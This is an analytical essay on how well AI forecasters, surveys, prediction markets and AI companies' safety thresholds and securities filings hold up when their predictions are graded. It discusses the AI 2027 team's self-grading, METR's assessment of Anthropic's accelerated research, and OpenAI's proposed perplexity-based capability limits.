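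The person who writes a question on Manifold can let someone better placed decide how it resolves. The question about Christiano and Yudkowsky's Olympiad bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, was to resolve to "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. This rule works only with honest bettors. The Forecasting newsletter (2025) describes a Manifold user who lost borrowed play money betting on elections, then tried to clear the debt by getting a wrong answer accepted on a question about the Canadian election. The site reversed the transfers, which left the user with a debt of five million in play money.

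### AI 2027 after ten months

Few forecasters have published as much that can be graded as the AI 2027 team. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might develop from unreliable assistants in 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The team found claims about the future "frustratingly vague" and tried to be concrete. One of them, Eli Lifland, later said in an interview (AXRP's *50*, 2026) that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but a specific one is valuable even when it is unlikely.

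The title causes confusion because 2027 was the team's most likely single year for AGI (the mode), while their medians were later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median is the end of 2029, when the total chance reaches 50%.

On the day *AI 2027* was published, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the median forecast of its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved to 2028. He suggested that readers treat the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. The explanation therefore wasn't an excuse invented later, though the team didn't add a similar note to the scenario's own page until November 2025.

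In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario. For example, OpenAI's market value was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value by October, so growth that was predicted to take two months took about six, a pace of roughly a third.

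They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. They had predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected increase. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

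The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them by subject and then averaged the groups, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. If those seven were exactly on pace, the other eight averaged about 53%. Lifland and Kokotajlo argued that computing power is a weaker sign of AI's progress than AI's abilities are, so grouping by subject was a reasonable choice, and it gave them a less flattering result.

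A mistake in a graph made another grade ambiguous. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. At 80% success, the horizon for coding tasks was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model. But the graph they had shown the public contained an error, and growth was only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph. They reported both figures. The 1.04 is the better guide to whether the model works, but 0.66 is the fair grade for their public prediction, since readers could hold them only to the curve they had seen.

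They judged most of the unquantified predictions to be on pace, and marked themselves down where the scenario was wrong. For example, its leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they estimated the real lead at zero to two months. They also admitted that some predictions were easy because they were already true in April 2025. A reader who commented on the grading was less generous about the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", giving it a B or B-minus because the team had never said how often. The reader had taken the word to mean every day or every week.

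The blog Second Thoughts made the more serious criticism that, by the team's own estimate, AI's "uplift" (how much it speeds up AI companies' software research) was at only 17% of the predicted level. The 65% came mainly from measures like benchmark scores and data centre construction. A member of the team replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Uplift scored badly partly because the team had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the story, so by the end of 2025 uplift had only reached the level they had originally assumed for the start.

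Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75% in July 2026, and the next month *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90%. But the figures are not directly comparable, because their team, the AI Futures Project, had removed the old predictions about benchmarks and computing power. Removing them makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but it would be a poor way to judge the forecasters, because it takes the SWE-bench miss out of the average, along with some successes on computing power.

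The team's largest error in August was about how much the public worries about AI. A survey showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI did seem to be on more people's minds. They may be right, but Kahneman's point that people get clever at explaining away unwelcome results applies here too. They kept the error in the record, which is what matters. They also conceded that the scenario was wrong about the Chinese state merging its AI projects in mid-2026.

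### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

The grades concern what the team predicted in 2025. It has also kept changing its forecasts of what comes next. The table follows Kokotajlo's.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
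| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The milestones changed too, which makes the dates harder to compare. An "Automated Coder" exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. The second standard is harder to meet, so the move from mid-2028 in April to the end of 2028 in August did not mean the forecasters expected slower progress.

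Lifland's dates were later than Kokotajlo's but moved in a similar way, from 2030 at the time of publication to the early 2030s in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that he then moved his date earlier by about as much as Kokotajlo did.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its earlier rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

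They also disclosed that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. On the logarithmic score, the penalty for that forecast is more than 4.6 bits. They had first predicted progress that was too fast and then progress that was too slow, which gives readers good reason to doubt the model, and they say they could not reach strong conclusions about what was wrong with it. The new forecast also relies heavily on METR's report, and METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one.

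Since August, the team's forecasts have described what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The team admitted that it had not been clear about this before and that some members had been assuming the opposite. The condition is legitimate, but the team is also campaigning for an industry-wide pause, and if companies paused in 2027, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong. Smaller delays are more likely to cause disputes about whether the condition was met. The team could prevent these by saying now what counts as a slowdown, such as a law or signed agreement that caps the size of training runs.

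### Telling an update from an escape

A forecaster can keep giving later dates without being evasive. Suppose a forecaster, Farid, thinks that, as long as AGI has not arrived, it has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it doesn't arrive within three years is 0.8³, or 51%, so his median is just over three years away. If a year passes without AGI, his median is still just over three years away, so his forecast date is a year later even though he hasn't changed his mind.

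Farid's forecasts still lose credibility as years pass without AGI. Each such year favours a rival who thought AGI had almost no chance of arriving, by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8. After ten years the ratio is about 9 to 1. Readers can work this out from a record of all ten forecasts, but not from the latest date alone. Someone like Musk, who said "next year for sure", loses much more credibility, because one failed prediction counts heavily against a forecaster who was nearly certain.

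The direction of the changes is also informative. Forecasters who can tell that their next revision will be to a later date should have made it already. Farid's median is an exception because it moves later whenever nothing happens, though his 20% a year stays the same. The AI 2027 team moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, and its April update began with a reminder that it had promised to revise in both directions. Three moves in the same direction in 2026 are a mild sign that the spring and summer ones were too small.

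The best updates also state the size of the mistake. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes "a key place where I was wrong". The writer had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about 20 times longer. The post links to the earlier predictions so that anyone can confirm the error.

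On 13 November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has hosted much of this debate, announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel (2026) would probably have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel relied partly on METR's report and partly on mathematics, where AI had gone from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Patel argued that finding better ways to train models resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, because it rewards persistence and the results are easy to check.

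Patel's earlier forecast was still years from falling due, so Patel was not dodging a failed prediction, and states that forecast at the top of *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). In the same essay, Patel also stands by an older argument that models' weakness at learning on the job limits how useful they are. But Patel's forecasts are harder to score than Kokotajlo's. "Plausibly as early as next year" could mean 10% or 40%, and the essay gives no probability for 2030 either.

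The two changes of mind are not independent evidence either. Both followed the METR report within about a week, and Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working on significant parts of the essay. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many other people were reconsidering their timelines because of the same report. If METR's estimate is wrong, many of them will be wrong too.

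Two weeks later Patel recorded a conversation containing more forecasts that can be graded. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil of Mechanize gives about 20%. On a logarithmic score, Kokotajlo will gain at least 1.3 bits on Erdil if it happens, and Erdil will gain at least 0.7 on Kokotajlo if it doesn't. Erdil is a sceptic whose median for full automation is 2040, but he also made a bold prediction that readers can check in about a year. He said that by then AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

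### What 421 people expected of 2025

In a survey around the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI for the public, asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI 2027 team. The participants were not a representative sample. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

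| Question | Level when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
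| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for the benchmarks were mostly good. Forecasters did worst on Cybench, partly because many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. They also underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still have produced only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew nearly fivefold.

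People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but were about as accurate as everyone else. As Epoch AI points out, two people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about whether those scores mean much.

Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' risk ratings under its own safety framework. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and all three ratings rose. These probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI had dropped that category. OpenAI sets the ratings itself, so it determined the results of forecasts about its own models.

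Survey questions can go out of date almost as soon as people answer them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey of the institute's expert panel that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

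### Hits, partials and misses

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has made and graded its own predictions since 2018. The State of AI Report (2026) lists 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among its 69 graded forecasts. The success rate is 48% if partials count as misses, 57% if they get half credit and 67% if they count as hits, so it depends a good deal on the least clear-cut grades. Five of the ten forecasts from 2025 were graded partial, compared with eight of the 59 earlier ones.

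The editors warn readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion" because they grade themselves. They publish a reason for every verdict and say they never edit a prediction afterwards. They have also been strict about dates. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, and they marked the prediction a miss even though it came true later.

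Even so, nobody can tell from these numbers how good the forecasters are, because the predictions have no probabilities. If each event had a 10% chance, we would expect about seven hits in 69 by luck, and 33 would be very surprising, but if each had an even chance, we would expect about 34. The editors say that most of their predictions are of unlikely events, which is plausible, but readers have to trust them about how unlikely.

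Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, avoided this problem when she made ten predictions in January about 2026. In each of five fields, she named a task she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. She assessed the predictions on 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Field | Task with an 80% chance | In August | Task with a 20% chance | In August |
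|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play *Slay the Spire 2* like a top player after 50 hours of practice | Not yet |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
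| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the trashiest on sale | Probably | Make a game as good as one of two she named | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Ambiguous |

A well-calibrated forecaster would expect about four of the 80% tasks and one of the 20% tasks to be done by 31 December, and Cotra seems to be heading for roughly that or a little more. Ten predictions are too few to prove much. She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

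Her wording made the prediction in the last row hard to grade. AI had by then resolved more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people told her that it could not explain its work well enough to write the paper. She felt that AI had met the prediction "in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, but a stricter grader would say that the prediction required a paper.

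Cotra delegated much of the checking to two AI models, Fable and Sol. Fable judged that AI had probably already planned a birthday party somewhere without anyone reporting it, but Sol disagreed, and Cotra sided with Sol. Fable also judged at first that AI had made the four-minute film, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming, so AI can evidently be too generous in grading AI. Cotra also noted that her choice of tasks was biased, because she had preferred tasks that were easy to specify, and those are disproportionately easy for AI.

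When forecasters don't grade their own predictions, outsiders have to decide what the forecasters meant. One reader scored eight claims from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* two years after he published it, and found three on track, one wrong and four that nobody could yet settle. The wrong claim was that freely available models would fall far behind. The reader did not count his forecast of $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026 as correct, because AI companies were selling far less. But the AI Prophecy Index, which tracks 56 predictions by Aschenbrenner, Cotra and the researcher Carl Shulman, marks that forecast as confirmed. Its grader added up all the cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, much of which has nothing to do with AI.

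The index carries a warning that its verdicts are "AI-assisted" and that readers should check the sources. One entry, for example, states that a gold medal at the 2025 Olympiad required solving all six problems, when five were enough. Ledger keepers can at least make checking easy. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links every news item to an archived copy of the page it quotes, so the evidence will survive if somebody deletes the original.

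The AI Prophecy Index can grade the three people it covers because they have all set out their views at length. Like Jessica Taylor's list for 2025, this gives an advantage to public figures who offer one vague sentence a year, since they leave an outsider little to record.

### "Architects of AI"

Betting markets have professional rule-writers and large sums at stake, but they still run into outcomes nobody foresaw. In December 2025 *Time* magazine named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. *The limits of prediction markets* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that people had by then bet $55 million on the choice at Polymarket and $19 million at Kalshi. They could bet on "AI" or on individuals such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, but nobody had anticipated the magazine's phrase.

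Kalshi and Polymarket both decided that *Time*'s choice of the "Architects of AI" as Person of the Year did not count as a choice of "AI". 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year* reports that more than $6 million had been bet on "AI" at Polymarket alone, and that the losers were furious. Briefly's *Kalshi users are in an uproar* quotes an example from Polymarket's rules that supports its decision. If *Time* had chosen "The MAGA movement", a bet on Donald Trump would have lost even with Trump on the cover.

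The companies then paid different people. According to AllMind, Polymarket paid those who had bet on "Other", while Kalshi paid those who had backed individuals the magazine named, such as Huang and Sam Altman. Manifold's *Who will be TIME Magazine's 2025 Person of the Year?* split the payout, with 51% for "Other" and 12% each for Altman, Huang, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. All three answers are defensible, but a bettor who had correctly predicted that *Time* would honour the AI industry could win or lose depending on the site.

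The sites also handle disputes differently. According to an essay on interest.co.nz, Polymarket puts controversial outcomes to a vote of holders of a particular cryptocurrency token, while Kalshi has no formal dispute process. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports a lawsuit, filed no later than July 2026, alleging that Polymarket's method of settling questions is open to manipulation.

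A market can also follow its rules and still mislead people who read only the headline. Polymarket ran a question on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows that the answer depended on whether either of two organisations that run AI mathematics challenges reported a win. Neither had organised the attempts by OpenAI and Google. About $1 million was traded, and the last trades put the chance of a "yes" at about 0.1%, although AI had reached the gold standard in July. The price of the same question for 2026 was at one point 73 cents on the dollar, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. Anyone who took either price as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability would have been badly misinformed, because the traders were betting on what the named organisations would announce.

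## Can AI companies be held to what they predict?

The heads of AI companies make the most quoted forecasts about AI, but they seldom bet on them or give probabilities that anyone could score. Their companies publish safety policies, sometimes let outsiders examine internal data, and file documents with financial regulators if they want to sell shares to the public. Each of these can make it easier to hold a company to its predictions than an interview does.

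A safety policy can contain an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated step if AI reaches a stated level of ability. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it won't release the model until outside testers have spent a month trying and failing to extract the instructions. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the promise, because the company doesn't have to act on it until the model exists. But the promise needs a clear event, a measure and a judge, as a bet does, and a response that the company can't quietly change.

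In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the policy's third version abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The current policy still contains thresholds, and in November 2026 Anthropic said it had met one of them.

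### Twice as fast as what?

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to that. The other way, which has several conditions, is a doubling of the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress.

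| Condition | What an outsider would need in order to check it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic observes or expects a doubling | Scores for unreleased models, or the company's own forecasts |
| The pace is double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and double its fastest extended pace without such help | Agreement on which months count as the baseline |
| AI's contribution plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling | A way to separate it from extra staff and computing power |
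| Continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration | A forecast |

The baseline makes a large difference. Suppose Anthropic's models gained an average of 12 points a year on some index before AI helped much with research, and 15 points a year during their best stretch. A pace of 24 points a year would be twice the average but only 1.6 times the best stretch, so it would miss the threshold if the best stretch were the baseline.

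The policy also distinguishes between faster progress and more productive staff. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how that could be consistent with models improving only twice as fast. A model's ability depends on both computing power and training methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of finding methods rises with the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers have to work nine times as fast to find methods three times as fast. Cotra roughly estimates that doubling progress required a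 speed-up of four to nine times at first and requires about ten now, because the easiest ideas have already been found.

A company could therefore sound as if it were racing ahead or barely accelerating, depending on which figure it quoted. Anthropic deserves credit for specifying in its policy which figure to use.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Until this autumn Anthropic was the main judge of its own progress. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, because its models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, objecting that the sample was small, that Anthropic had framed the questions poorly, and that people are hard to calibrate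 on such surveys.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version Anthropic showed to METR, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

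METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers a poor idea of how close to 2 the company was. If the estimate has a wide margin of error and is as likely to be too low as too high, there is almost a 50% chance that the true factor is above 2. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, though perhaps not by much.

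METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It says that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, but that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR's estimate of a doubled pace by October was also uncertain. Its main analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and subjectively estimated AI's share of the current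 acceleration at about 80%.

The quality of this kind of outside measurement depends on the evaluator's access and independence. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not take payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to models and free usage. Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with staff for 11 weeks. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

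Anthropic also kept the right to redact, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, especially for a company worried about AI improving too quickly, but it could also be an excuse for hiding an embarrassing number. METR could say where a redaction had affected its conclusions, but it said readers still had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

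### What a securities filing adds

Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, it announced that it had filed a registration statement (Form S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (Anthropic, 2026). By 10 November, it was offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The total, roughly $58 billion to $64 billion, is far larger than the stakes of any bet about AI so far.

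The company's account of its threshold changed twice in fifteen days:

- On 26 October it warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards, and said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
- On 2 November it added that it had failed to identify such an acceleration in time in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and on its "overall rate of progress", not on its observations of current ones.

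Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a company's registration statement contained a materially false or misleading statement when it took effect, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's registration statement had not yet taken effect on 10 November.

US law treats forecasts more leniently than statements of fact. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from private lawsuits, but not from SEC action, over "forward-looking statements" such as plans and projections. A company generally has this protection if it labels the statement as forward-looking and gives meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if the investors can't prove that it knew the statement was false. This protection does not cover initial public offerings, such as Anthropic's. Courts may still dismiss a claim about a forecast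 in an offering if the company gave specific enough warnings with it.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. It can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion.

Securities law therefore tests whether a company believed its forecast and had a proper basis for it, not whether the forecast was accurate. If Anthropic's internal forecasts had shown no doubling, investors who lost money might have a case against it. If it sincerely expected a doubling that never came, they probably wouldn't, although a scoring rule would penalise the forecast. People who fear AI but own no shares can't sue under these rules.

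Companies also have a legal reason to write "may", since a warning seldom gets anyone sued. But in 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim against Google's parent company, Alphabet, and held that describing a risk as hypothetical can be misleading once it has already happened. Whatever Anthropic's reason for the November change, its admission that it had missed an acceleration was more informative than a warning that it might miss one.

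### Expected or observed?

A threshold that depended only on observation would trigger late. By the time benchmark scores show that models are improving faster, the company has already done the research that produced those models and may already be doing faster research on their successors. If Anthropic can act on what it expects, it has a chance to take precautions earlier.

But a declaration based on expectation is much harder for outsiders to check. Evidence about current models can't refute it. Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, and Zinner points out that this is consistent with the filing. The filing does not name the future models, the size of the acceleration or the date. "Expect" could mean a 51% chance or a 95% chance. METR saw some of the company's forecasts for future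 models, but Anthropic redacted them.

Cotra argued four days before the filing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, using only METR's public report and the policy. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The observed half of the threshold is therefore clear enough for an outsider to apply, though others might choose a different baseline and disagree.

The word "expect" makes the promise stricter. If the threshold covered only observed acceleration, Anthropic could privately forecast a doubling and say nothing without breaking its policy. Under the current wording, that silence would break the policy, and an auditor or a court could in principle compare the company's internal forecasts with what it told the public. The clause still does not give outsiders a prediction to test.

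It is also hard to say whether the declaration went against Anthropic's interests. A company that admits reaching a danger threshold invites regulation. But according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it tells investors that rivals will beat it if it doesn't, so some investors will read the declaration as good news.

Anthropic could make the expectation testable by publishing something like this: *There is an 80% chance that from November 2026 to November 2027 Anthropic's models will improve at least twice as fast as in their fastest year before AI helped much with research. METR will calculate this using the index and baseline in its November 2026 report.* If publishing the number immediately would help competitors, the company could give it to METR to publish a year later.

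### What happens after the threshold

Anthropic's policy defines the trigger more precisely than the response. The company plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans security research and systematic checks of whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims their developers intend. It wants its internal testers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all its public bug-bounty participants combined. Somebody could check that aim by having both groups attack the same model and counting the successes.

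The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In September Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Mowshowitz takes the S-1 to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone. On 10 November the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met its threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in its newsroom or on its policy page.

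Calvin and Amodei could therefore agree that the threshold has been met and still disagree about whether the commitment worked, since it produced a public admission but did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

### The category that disappeared

A company can also drop the measure a prediction depends on before the prediction can be checked. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated its models' risks in four areas, including persuasion, as low, medium, high or critical. The AI Digest survey asked whether the persuasion rating would rise from medium to high during 2025, and the median forecaster gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category, and the organisers marked the question "N/A", as Epoch AI reports.

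A 40% forecast would have earned a Brier score of 0.36 if the rating had risen and 0.16 if it had not. Nobody got a score, because OpenAI deleted the scale. It had a case for the change, since it said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on political use and its investigations of misuse. But a company can move a risk to another department and keep the scale, and OpenAI could have kept publishing the rating until the end of the year.

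The question could also have named three researchers to apply the 2023 definition to OpenAI's latest model if the company abandoned its scale. Without such a clause, resolving a forecast about a company's rating depends on whether the company chooses to keep rating itself.

### Limiting AI by how well it predicts text

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

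Perplexity is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of a model's pretraining loss. A loss of 0.77 gives a perplexity of about 2.2, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Perplexity has advantages as a measure for a treaty. Anyone with access to the model can calculate it with little compute, no panel has to decide whether an answer is good, and it does not reach a ceiling as exam scores do.

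Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Companies usually want high test scores, but a company close to a limit on perplexity would want its model to look weak. It could leave most computer code out of pretraining and teach the model to program in a later stage. The model's perplexity on a sample of code would then stay high even though it programmed well. Ivanov also found that models gain ability from later training when their perplexity stays the same. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore reward companies for focusing on later training.

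It is also unclear how a model's perplexity compares with human ability. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured people in a similar way in 1951 by asking them to guess a text letter by letter. But a model that guesses letters twice as well as a person isn't necessarily twice as good at anything else, such as breaking into computers or running a company.

Perplexity might still work as one of several triggers. An outside evaluator could keep the test text secret, measure each model before and after its later training, and add tests of the abilities people worry about. A company would then have to hide its progress on every measure to stay under the limit. Altman and Brockman would also need to say who decides whether safeguards are "adequate", a term that is vaguer than perplexity and at least as important.

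### Flexible promises and fixed ones

In a public reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei defended the changes to Anthropic's policy as necessary for flexibility. His argument is partly convincing. Models soon outgrew the tests behind early thresholds, as Barnett and Besiroglu found with their milestones. A company that stopped alone might let less careful rivals take the lead, and Amodei believes that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only while it is among the leaders. Demanding strict promises could also deter companies from making any.

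A company feels most pressure to change a threshold when it is about to reach it, which is also when outsiders have most reason to doubt its motives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its policy, and the company declared that it had met the threshold in November. The company would list the change as an "update" whether the new definition was better or just more convenient.

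Companies could keep most of their flexibility to change their criteria while following a fixed procedure. They could announce each change six months before it took effect, then report their results under both the old and new wording for a year. A company would lose only some time if the new wording were simply better, but if the change had moved a threshold out of reach, everyone would see that the old threshold had been crossed.

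A company that is unwilling to stop alone for fear of losing to rivals could publish a conditional promise, since a better definition won't help it. For example, it could promise to train no model above a stated size for six months if four named competitors sign the same text and METR can inspect all five. The company would give up nothing while the others refused. If they signed, everyone could check whether it kept its promise.
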